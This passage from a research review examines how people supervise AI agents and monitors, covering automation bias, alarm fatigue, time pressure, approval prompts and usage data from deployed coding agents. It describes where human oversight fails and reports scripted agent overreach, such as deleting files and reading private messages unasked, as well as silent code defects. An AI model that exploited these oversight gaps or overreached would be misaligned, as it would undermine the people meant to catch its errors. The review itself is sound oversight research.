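If the invented person upheld 65% of false alarms instead of 10%, asking a person would be much less useful. With harm growing at 0.1 units a second, the loss per alarm under confirm-first would be 13.7 units instead of 4.5, compared with 16.6 for a machine-only stop. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because someone who upholds so many false alarms would probably also dismiss fewer true ones.

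Professional pilots made similar errors in a simulator, in their case false stops. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that there were five other signs of a fire to check. Virtually all of them shut down an engine anyway, then said on a questionnaire that the message alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire. In an experiment by other researchers, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those with paper checklists.

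These results are more than 25 years old, but newer work confirms that wrong advice misleads experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then to repeat the task two weeks later with an AI's prediction shown. The prediction made their estimates more accurate on average. But in 38 of 560 cases, or about 7%, an expert moved from the right side of a clinically important threshold to the wrong side, where the AI's prediction also was. In 29 cases, an expert moved the other way. Some of the 38 moves may have been ordinary variation between estimates made two weeks apart, since no group repeated the task without the AI. The 7% is a share of all the estimates, including those for which the AI was right, so it cannot be compared directly with the 65% in the 1999 experiment.

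Trauma doctors resisted wrong advice much better. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 35 clinicians had limited time to decide whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A display summarised the case and then gave a recommendation that was right three times out of four. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendation as with no support, and decisions took no longer. Wrong recommendations appeared in 71 decisions, but clinicians switched to a wrong answer after seeing one only twice. They had usually made up their minds already. In about a third of all the decisions where a recommendation was due, they had answered and moved on before it appeared.

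### Complying with alarms and relying on silence

Joachim Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes two kinds of trust in an alarm. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means carrying on as normal while it is silent. Someone may do one without the other. For example, a supervisor who has seen a monitor raise many false alarms may ignore its next alarm, yet still assume that all is well when there is no alarm.

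Too much compliance produces errors of commission, like those of the pilots, and too much reliance produces errors of omission. Too little compliance also leads to missed stops, which is the "cry-wolf" effect, in which people who have heard many false alarms no longer respond to real ones.

The two kinds of trust are not fully independent. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked where people looked while they flew a simulated drone. Some had no alerts, some had perfect alerts, and two groups had alerts that were 60% reliable, prone either to false alarms or to misses. The results were consistent with Meyer's distinction. In other experiments, aids prone to false alarms reduced compliance more than reliance, and aids prone to misses reduced reliance more than compliance, but each had some effect on both. A person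 tired of false alarms may also start checking for problems when no alarm sounds, which would be useful if it did not take attention away from other work.

There is good evidence for the cry-wolf effect, but people do not stop responding to unreliable alarms altogether. Huegli (2021), in *Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance*, a study of airport security screeners, treats it as well established that compliance depends on the share of alarms that are genuine. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* found a weaker adjustment among students who looked for a visual signal with the help of a warning light. The experimenters varied whether the light carried any information, but the students adapted only partly and kept responding to a useless warning throughout the experiment. It was hardest to ignore when it was built into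 the display they were judging. This suggests that people may follow a bad alarm too often over one session, but the experiment does not show whether they would still do so after months of using it.

People who use monitors for AI agents could learn from experience to doubt the alarms and trust the silence, and both lead to missed stops. In the example from the previous section, only 17% of alarms were genuine. The same monitor stayed silent on about 995,000 of a million actions, and all but 170 of those (99.98%) were harmless. People in the laboratory experiments mostly learned something different, because the aids' alarms were usually right and failures were common enough to notice.

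### Advice under time pressure

The most detailed experiments on how time pressure changes people's use of advice are in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024). Participants recruited online played doctors prescribing one medicine to each of a series of sick aliens. Each alien had its own logical rules linking symptoms to medicines, and the screen showed everything needed to work out the answer. The best medicine scored 1, an acceptable but inferior one scored 0.5, and a wrong one scored 0. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, and gave a short reason that participants could check.

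One group saw the recommendation along with the puzzle. Another had to answer first, then saw the recommendation and could change the answer. A third group had no help, and a fourth got a random mixture. Time pressure came from a clock for the whole session and a 60-second timer for each alien, which turned red when it ran out but did not end the puzzle. The researchers defined over-reliance as the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that the participant's answer matched, so it also counts cases where the participant would have made the same mistake alone.

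In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Over-reliance on advice shown first was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. But people who had worked with timers kept their hurried habits in later blocks without them, which made the two conditions harder to compare. The second experiment therefore gave each of 316 people a single 20-minute session, either with or without timers.

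| Help given | Average score, no timers → timers | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | n/a |
| Advice first | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
| Random mixture | 0.73 → 0.73 | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

*Results of the second experiment by Swaroop and colleagues.*

With timers, people who saw the advice first over-relied on it significantly more than people without timers, and were faster than the other two groups that had help. Their average score was about the same as in those groups, so Swaroop and colleagues conclude that showing advice first gives the better trade-off between speed and accuracy under pressure. That conclusion depends on all mistakes being about equally serious. If the advice is "this deletion is fine" and it is wrong, agreeing with it could do enough harm to outweigh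 all the time saved on the other decisions.

Getting advice mattered more than the order in which it came. Under time pressure, people without advice scored 0.51, and those with advice scored at least 0.73. Anyone arguing that people should decide on halts entirely alone would have to explain why advice would not help there too.

The experiment also found stable differences between people, with over-reliance in the first half of the session predicting over-reliance in the second. When the researchers split participants into two equal groups by how much they relied on wrong advice, the group that relied less did better than both the AI alone and people without help. Under time pressure, the other group did no better than the AI. Short personality questionnaires did not significantly predict which group a person would be in. An organisation choosing trusted operators might therefore learn more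 from a practice session that includes some wrong alarms than from an interview.

People who received advice on only some of the puzzles relied on it more than people who always received it, but only when there were no timers. Alarms are also occasional, so a reviewer who is not under time pressure may be more inclined to follow one than the participants were, on average, to follow advice.

### Where the time-pressure studies disagree

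In an older study, *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) also found that people searching for targets in a simulated drone flight depended more on an automated aid when under time pressure. This improved their overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was not. In another older experiment, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, people planning simulated missile strikes used the automation more often as time ran short, though their strategies did not change significantly.

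Rieger and Manzey (2022) found that time pressure did not improve overall performance in either of their two experiments. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image of luggage. When the aid gave its advice before the inspection, time pressure reduced performance whether or not people had an aid. When the advice came afterwards, time pressure reduced performance only for people without an aid. People working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

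Studies from 2025 and 2026 are also divided. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. The participants answered, then saw the verdict of a simulated face-recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time, and answered again. They changed their decision on 17.7% of trials after a 2-second view and on 14.8% after a 10-second view. They did not accept significantly more of the system's mistakes when they had less time, but the system made only two mistakes at each time setting, and the trend was towards accepting more. Accuracy on those trials fell by 44% after the wrong verdict in the 2-second condition and by 31% in the 10-second condition.

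In the pathology experiment, half of the estimates had a 10-second countdown. The rate of harmful reversals was the same with and without it, at 19 in 280. The errors in these reversals were larger with the countdown, averaging 28 percentage points from the true figure compared with 19 points without it. But with only 19 cases in each condition and wide variation among them, this difference could easily be chance. The evidence that the experts relied more on the AI under time pressure is stronger, since that comparison used nearly all the estimates and was statistically significant.

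Much of the disagreement probably comes from whether people see the AI's prediction before or after giving their own answer. Mastrianni and colleagues compare two experiments on this point. In one, by Rastogi and colleagues, people saw the prediction first, and more time made them more likely to abandon it when it was wrong. In the other, by Cao and colleagues, people answered first, and more time made them more likely to give up their own answer and accept the AI's. In both, people short of time stayed closer to whichever answer came first, an effect psychologists call anchoring. On this account, time pressure increases deference to the AI when its prediction comes first and reduces it when the person answers first.

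The face-matching result seems to contradict this, because people answered first and still deferred more under pressure. But Hua and colleagues limited only how long people could look at the faces, and gave them unlimited time to reconsider. A two-second look produces worse first answers, and so more disagreements with an accurate system. People also changed their minds mostly when they had been guessing. When the system was wrong, they switched to its answer 33% of the time after a guess, but only 6.7% of the time after an answer they called definite.

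This makes the early part of the time available for a halting decision especially important. A reviewer who has had time to see what the agent was doing before the alarm will have their own judgement to compare with the monitor's output. Without that time, the reviewer will probably follow the alarm.

### How long people take

The puzzle times above are for careful decisions with all the facts on one screen. Studies of automated driving come closer to an emergency, because they measure how quickly drivers take back control when the car signals that they must. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined 129 such studies. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average, but averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were faster in urgent situations and slower when they were holding a phone or looking at something other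 than the road. Times also varied more in experiments with longer averages.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, tested 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 miles an hour, with no emergency. The median time to take over was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had only been watching and 6.1 seconds for drivers who had been reading. The slowest driver in each condition took more than 20 seconds. A time limit based on the median would have been too short for the slowest drivers, so a company that relies on a person to confirm halts has to plan for slow responses as well as typical ones.

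Takeover times are probably a lower limit on how long someone supervising an AI agent needs to respond. A driver knows what to do when the signal comes and can put their hands on the wheel without deciding whether the signal is correct, but someone reading a flagged command has to decide that too. Even the fastest group of puzzle solvers, who had advice and a timer, took 41 seconds.

### Testing the remedies

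Asking people for their own judgement first is the remedy with the best evidence. In the second puzzle experiment, it was associated with over-reliance of 44% instead of 59% under time pressure, and it added 14 seconds to each decision. In an exploratory analysis, it raised scores on hard puzzles from 55% to 70% for the participants most prone to over-reliance. It made little difference to the others except to slow them down. But people who have committed to an answer may also resist good advice.

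Fourteen seconds could be too long under confirm-first but would matter little under stop-first. However, an alarm is itself advice, because a reviewer who knows that the monitor has paused the agent already knows the monitor's verdict. The software could still withhold the monitor's reason and level of suspicion until the reviewer had read the command and given an opinion.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model made people rely more on an AI's predictions, and much of the increase was on predictions that were wrong. Accuracy did not meaningfully change. The most persuasive explanations also slowed people down, although response times varied widely. Reasons that people can check quickly, like those in the alien puzzles, may work better than reasons written to convince.

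Telling people how reliable a machine is does not solve the problem either. Hua and colleagues told participants truthfully that the system was right 92.3% of the time. Participants' accuracy rose from 65.3% unaided to 78.9% with its help, but they would have done better by always accepting its answer. People cannot tell from an average accuracy which cases to doubt. They might be able to if the alarm showed how likely a threat was in each case. Research on subway screening supports using such alarms when the detector is only moderately reliable, but a plain yes-or-no signal when it is highly reliable, because a likelihood takes more mental effort to use.

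Skitka tested several remedies in a second experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs at the same cockpit task. Adding a second crew member, adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions, and telling students that they must verify every instruction all made no significant difference. Teaching students about the two kinds of automation error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 out of 6 to 2.59, but had no effect on how many events they missed when the aid was silent. One reason, Alberdi et al. (2009) suggest in their review of alerting tools, is that over-trust is only one of several mechanisms behind such errors, so training aimed at trust may not affect the others.

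In an experiment by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, holding airline pilots accountable did not significantly affect their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful.

Training with seeded failures means making the aid fail on purpose during practice, so that people learn to expect failures. Experiments with automated aids for supervising a technical system found that failures changed people's behaviour more than a run of reliable performance did. Like the lessons about automation error, this training takes time before the job but adds no required step when an alarm comes, though people may choose to do extra checking. If trainees see far more failures than they will meet at work, they could start to overrule a monitor that is usually right.

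Another approach is to have the person and the machine decide separately, so that neither influences the other. Hua and colleagues cite earlier face-matching research in which a statistical rule that combined human and machine decisions was more accurate than either alone. The person cannot defer to the machine, and the process takes as long as an unaided human judgement. To use this approach for halting an agent, a person would have to examine the agent's actions whether or not the machine had raised an alarm, which is practical for a small number of risky commands but not for everything an agent does.

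### Short sessions, low stakes and weak aids

Participants in the puzzle and face-matching experiments could not cause real harm, and most sessions lasted less than an hour. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that participants with raised stakes were, if anything, more likely than others to accept incorrect AI advice, although one might expect people to check more carefully when more depends on the answer. In the same experiment, people who took longer rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice. The extra time may not have caused either effect, since people may also take longer when they already doubt the machine.

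Experience may offer some protection. In the pathology study, experts relied less on the AI if they were more experienced or had been more confident in their unaided estimates. But the pilots who shut down an engine were also professionals who knew which other signs to check.

The aids in most of these experiments were also much weaker than current AI. The 1999 aid announced instrument readings that people could check at a glance, and it failed in about one of eight events. A current language model can give a fluent explanation for a wrong conclusion, and checking the conclusion may take longer than doing the task. It is more sensible to defer to a better machine, so an experiment that counts every agreement as a bias would be misleading.

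Better machines are also harder to study because they fail less often. In the 1999 experiment, each participant spent about 67 minutes at the controls and faced 100 events, six of which the aid missed. If the aid had missed only one event in a thousand, each participant would have needed about 67 hours to encounter six misses.

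## Experiments with people supervising AI agents

Participants in the laboratory experiments mostly judged a machine's advice, whereas someone supervising an AI agent has to judge its actions, and needs to remember what they asked for to tell whether an action goes too far. Since 2025 a few research groups have run experiments in which people supervise agents that shop, sort email, look things up or write programs. These experiments are small and carried no risk of real harm, but they measure how often people stop an agent that has gone wrong.

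### Three ways of giving permission

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested approval prompts on people with no professional software background. In August 2026, 113 people in the United States supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary to tidy the person's inbox, get them to the airport and finish their travel plans. The other seven were overreach, such as adding $12 of travel insurance, permanently deleting an old work timesheet and reading the person's private messages.

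One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the actions that an AI model escalated to them, and the rest ran automatically. A third group set rules before the day began, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Whenever the assistant asked, it waited for an answer, as under stop-first.

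| Group | People | Prompts per person | Seconds spent deciding | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 142 | 59.6% |
| Model escalates some actions | 44 | 10.0 | 120 | 53.9% |
| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 129 | 39.6% |

*Results of Yan's experiment. The time for standing rules includes setting them.*

The second group is the most informative about machine-assisted judgement. The model escalated ten actions, including all seven that were overreach, so 70% of its escalations were correct, compared with only 17% of the monitor's alarms in the earlier cost example. Even so, people approved 46.1% of the overreach that the model escalated.

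They also refused about 11% of the necessary actions that the model escalated. If harm grows by one unit a second in the cost example, these error rates would raise the expected loss under stop-first from 23.9 to about 51 units per alarm, compared with 16.8 for a machine-only stop. Stop-first would still do better than a machine-only stop if harm grew by less than about 0.28 units a second.

However, an escalation in this experiment was a weaker warning than an alarm. Yan told the second group that the assistant would ask about actions when it was unsure. The prompt described the action and offered two buttons, but gave no reason for the escalation. For example, a participant who was asked whether to buy a $25 airport lounge pass could not see that a model had judged the purchase to be outside the task. People might have refused more often if the prompt had told them.

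People in the second group saw fewer prompts and spent longer on each one, about 12 seconds compared with 8 in the first group, but they did not block more overreach. They may have taken longer only because the model had removed the easiest decisions. The results also do not show that escalation made people less careful. Yan had planned to compare the standing-rules group with each of the other two groups, but not those two with each other. The margins of error on the planned comparisons were 11 or 12 percentage points either way, so a gap of six points could easily be chance.

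Standing rules did worst at blocking overreach, mainly because most of them only postponed the decision until the assistant asked. Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions they saw (66.8%). Another 15 ran automatically because a rule allowed them, and "never" rules blocked 31. After adjusting for differences between actions, Yan found that this group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve every action. The 14.5-point gap with the escalation group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

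Yan first assigned people to groups at random, but later recruited extra people only for the standing-rules group. Without them, the group shrinks from 35 to 16 and the 20.1-point gap grows to 25.0, so the late recruits did not create the result. The simulated stakes are a bigger concern, since no money or files were real and a session took about 11 minutes. People might be more careful with their own bank accounts, although higher stakes did not have that effect in the advice experiment described earlier.

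Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control. The standing-rules group blocked the least but felt no less in control than the others. An organisation therefore can't use users' reports of feeling in control to judge whether its stop arrangements work.

### Were the approvals mistakes?

People may have approved these actions because they wanted them. Yan counted an action as overreach if the day's goals did not require it, but a good assistant sometimes does more than it was told. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the user's flight. Of the people asked to approve every action, 88% allowed the call, as did 84% of those in the escalation group. It would be odd to count this as a missed stop, because the call does no obvious harm.

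Preference is a less convincing explanation for the other six actions. Excluding the airport call, the first group approved 32% of the overreach they saw, the second 40% and the third 61%. More than a third of the first group let the assistant permanently delete a work timesheet they had not asked it to touch, and as many let it read their private messages. Excluding the call reduces the loss in the cost example only from 51 units to about 44.

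Yan also asked participants about similar actions before the task. In the standing-rules group, 56 of the overreach prompts were for actions the participant had earlier said the assistant should never take. Participants approved 24 of them. Yan suggests that they may have reconsidered when they saw the particular case, which would be reasonable.

But the wording also changed between the two occasions. The earlier question about bank records described the assistant looking through accounts "which you didn't ask it to open". The prompt during the task described only the action, reading recent bank transactions. To recognise it as overreach, people had to remember the day's goals and compare the action with them. Some may not have thought to do so, and if they missed the overreach, their approval would be weak evidence of what they wanted. Stating in the prompt that the action was unrequested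 would help separate the two explanations. If people still approved as many actions, preference would be the better explanation.

Reviewers can also disagree about which actions are risky. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had an AI model label 125 agent actions while playing three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Human reviewers might agree more or less, but an experiment that scores people against one researcher's labels will probably count some reasonable disagreements as errors. Yan's 46.1% is therefore best read as an upper limit on missed stops in the escalation group.

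### Errors that look like success

Programming mostly avoids this dispute, because a researcher can write down the requirements and test whether the code meets them. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short tasks each, and an AI agent wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct. In two others it had an obvious fault that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two it had a silent defect, meaning the code broke a requirement but passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

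In one task, the agent had to add up a gym member's charges and subtract any refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed this error, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero.

Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed (79%), they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were nearly as confident when they missed a defect as when they caught one, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor reason to let an agent continue.

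The time participants spent on a task was a better guide to whether they caught the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This doesn't prove that participants would have caught more defects by taking longer, because those who found a defect then had to spend time fixing it.

Most of the people who missed defects had tried to check the code. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the compulsory checks. But in 23 cases they made only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 they tested a risk related to the task's requirements, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. They recognised the problem in 30 of the 35 and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects in other ways.

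Halting an agent does not require fixing anything. By that standard, participants succeeded in 32 of the 71 cases (45%), compared with the 39% they fixed.

More skilled programmers fixed more of their silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. An organisation choosing a trusted operator should probably look for someone who understands the work, even if they have used agents less.

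A recent failure may also make people more watchful, but perhaps not for long. When a silent defect came directly after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9.1%). Only 12 people contributed to the first figure and 6 to the second. Across all the tasks, participants succeeded about as often before seeing a visible failure (39%) as after (40%). The tasks also varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%, but the difference between 50% and 9.1% remained after the researchers adjusted for this. They consider the fading effect tentative and say it needs a larger study.

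Feedback on their own mistakes may have had a more lasting effect. After three tasks, participants learned which of their solutions had worked. They fixed 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% afterwards. They did not check more often after it, but they recognised more of the defects. One participant recalled suspecting "a trap in the questions" after failing a task that had seemed to go well. Practice could explain some of the improvement, but the result fits the case for training operators on deliberate failures.

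### Watching an agent use a computer

The programmers reviewed code that the agent had already written, so they had nothing to interrupt. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) began by studying people who supervised an agent while it worked. Twelve employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that operates a web browser, to run three tasks at once. They could watch the browser, take control of it at any time, edit the agent's plan and approve or refuse important actions.

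Even so, 16 of the 31 completed attempts gave a wrong result, and participants who noticed a problem did not always intervene. One task was to work out whether a family would save money with annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts the agent could not find a child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided not to check further, saying "I'm just gonna trust it".

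The researchers then tested whether a better display would help people find errors in completed runs. Twelve people tried three kinds of summary. They rejected wrong results 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong result often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

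In the final study, 12 new participants each used both the ordinary display and an improved one built around the requirements and assumptions, with different tasks for each. Accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1%. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of 24 wrong results with each display, so the whole gain came from rejecting two fewer correct results with the improved one. Their average confidence when accepting a wrong result rose from 3.64 to 4.82 out of 7 with the improved display. If reviewers of a paused agent had such a display, they might let it resume just as often when it was wrong, and with more confidence.

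Supervision looked more successful in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Dark patterns are designs that steer users into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share their data. Twenty-two people each completed eight tasks alone on websites containing dark patterns, and supervised recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browser-using agent, performing eight others. They could pause the recording, approve by letting it continue, or disagree by skipping it.

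People avoided the pre-ticked box 33% of the time when working alone and 80% of the time when supervising Operator. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show that avoidance rose in ten, stayed the same in four where everyone already succeeded, and fell in two.

Much of the improvement may also be due to Operator rather than its supervisors. When the researchers tested it alone, it avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns and stopped to ask the user in the other five. On those five, people supervising it avoided the dark pattern between 25% and 82% of the time, averaging 54%. The 25% was for a site that made optional registration look compulsory, a pattern that people working alone avoided 40% of the time.

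Most participants stepped in at the first unexpected behaviour, such as the agent failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. They stopped some harmful actions this way without identifying the dark pattern. Otherwise they tended to accept the agent's choices without further thought. They also looked at less of the page. One participant, whose agent had picked a product, said, "I did not even see other ones." Participants reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of the supervised tasks, compared with 59% of those they did alone.

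### Waiting for a sign of trouble

In these experiments, people mostly reacted when something visibly failed or surprised them. When the agent's work looked normal, they seldom thought of a specific reason to doubt it. The programmers relied on checks that passed, and the Magentic-UI users on steps that seemed sensible. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) describes similar behaviour among professional developers, who treat test results as a guarantee that an agent's code is correct. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 52.3% of software practitioners reported checking the result after the agent had finished, when it was too late to halt the agent.

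The programmers' errors resemble the errors of omission in the cockpit experiments, but they are harder to correct. The students who missed events in the cockpit only needed to look at accurate gauges, whereas the programmers had to think of a way the code might be wrong and then devise a test for it. Asking people to watch an agent more closely may therefore achieve little if they don't know what to look for.

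Some of this inattention is sensible. Participants in several of the studies described checking less when little was at stake, and a person who questioned every step would save no time by using an agent. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* complained that following an agent too closely made them "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone benefiting from it. But a serious error may look just like routine work until the harm is done.

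A monitor can help by making a hidden problem visible. The results from Yan's second group suggest that an alarm should explain what is wrong with an action as well as flag it. For a deletion, it could show the user's instruction beside the path and point out that the folder lies outside the one the user named. None of these experiments tested such an alarm. It could also lead people to take the monitor's silence as stronger evidence that nothing is wrong, as the programmers did with the passing checks.

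### The missing deadline

None of these experiments required a person to stop a running agent by a deadline. Yan's assistant waited for an answer, Dissanayake and colleagues' agent had already written the code, and Tang and colleagues used recordings. The Magentic-UI users could intervene in a live run, but the researchers did not measure whether users intervened in time. In the researchers' final study, a timer turned red after five minutes, but there was no penalty for continuing. The results are therefore relevant to stop-first and to reviewing finished work, but provide little evidence about confirm-first, where harm continues while the person decides.

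Two other studies come close to testing how people decide when to halt an AI agent. In *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), people supervised drones through 20 trials of a time-critical task, with alerts from an AI assistant, but their job was to detect things, not to halt the assistant or a drone that had gone wrong. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tests the decision to intervene, but the supervisor is an AI model. Before every irreversible action, the supervisor sees the task, everything the agent has done so far and the action it is about to take. It can let the agent proceed or, once in each run, replace the action with another. Both needless interventions and missed mistakes count against it.

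Showing people the same information with a countdown would come much closer to the missing experiment. Some participants might have ten seconds to decide and others a minute, and the agent could either keep running or pause in the meantime. If the researchers also varied how often the alarm was wrong, they could replace the invented numbers in the earlier cost example with measured ones.

The experiments also leave open how fatigue affects supervisors. Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 actions and then becomes steadily less reliable. Sending every action to this reviewer let through 57% of the dangerous ones, compared with 42% when the system sent only 64% of actions. This result follows directly from the assumption that the reviewer tires, and Turan leaves it to a future study to measure how quickly real people do. An 11-minute session like Yan's is too short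 to measure this. None of these experiments used trained operators whose job was to order a halt.

Yan proposes a different kind of countdown for reversible actions. The agent would announce the action and carry it out after a short delay unless the user cancelled. Users would face far fewer prompts, but the agent would treat silence as consent, and users in these experiments seldom objected to an action that looked normal.

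## Usage records from deployed AI agents

Usage records cover people who work with agents on their own files for months, whereas people in experiments usually supervise an agent for about an hour on work that isn't theirs. The largest sets of records come from Anthropic, which sells the agent they describe and benefits when customers trust it with longer tasks. Privacy rules kept its researchers from reading the sessions, so they had Claude classify them. The reported reasons for interrupting and the difficulty of the tasks depend on Claude's classifications, but the counts of approvals and interruptions don't depend much on them.

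### Why approvals and interruptions both rise

Anthropic compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with automatic approval for every action about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with about ten sessions. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes.

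The two trends are compatible because people can supervise in different ways. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one before it runs and rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who has turned off approval prompts has to interrupt to stop the agent. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still watch and step in when it matters. It also acknowledges that they may set harder tasks, which need more correction however closely anyone watches. The two averages may also partly describe different people, some of whom approve everything and rarely watch the agent.

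"Experienced" also has an unusual meaning in this comparison, which covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. The experienced group would exclude people who gave up early, for example after losing files in their first week.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI systems wears down the attention and skill that supervision requires. They start from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", which holds that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. If their agents attempt more, experienced users could interrupt nearly twice as often and still miss a growing share of the serious errors.

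Interruption counts cannot show whether people stopped agents in time. That would require knowing what the agent was about to do at each interruption, how much of the time budget was left, and how many harmful actions nobody interrupted. The reasons for interrupting help only a little. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Claude attributed 32% to people supplying missing technical context or corrections, 17% to the agent being slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% to people having received enough help to carry on alone. Preventing harm is not among the five common reasons Anthropic lists, though some of the corrections may have prevented it.

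The company's internal records are more encouraging. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled. The rising success rate suggests that people intervened less because there was less to correct, not because they were paying less attention.

Complex tasks had less human supervision than simple ones on Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build agents. Claude found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of the nearly one million actions sampled appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions.

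### When the agent stops to ask

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also asked more often than people interrupted it, and its questions increased faster with task complexity than interruptions did. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty. The company adds that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect the numbers.

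The agent paused to offer choices and seek approval, but also to gather diagnostic information or test results (21% of pauses) and to request missing passwords or access (12%). Anthropic did not report whether the agent was more likely to pause before actions that would have turned out badly, as the Off-Switch Game requires of a well-calibrated machine. The agent asked more questions on hard tasks, but that is only weak evidence that it met this requirement.

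### Skimming the prompts

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's account of March 2026, and 97% according to its August announcement. Even careful reviewers could have rates this high. If one action in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer would accept 99.9%. Users' rejection of 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval is more revealing. They evidently do refuse some requests, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

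People's own accounts support the idea of approval fatigue, in which someone who sees many prompts stops paying attention to them. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026 and then surveyed others. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike: "So after that, I stopped caring." Another said they had three hours to deliver some code and let the agent write it without reading any of it.

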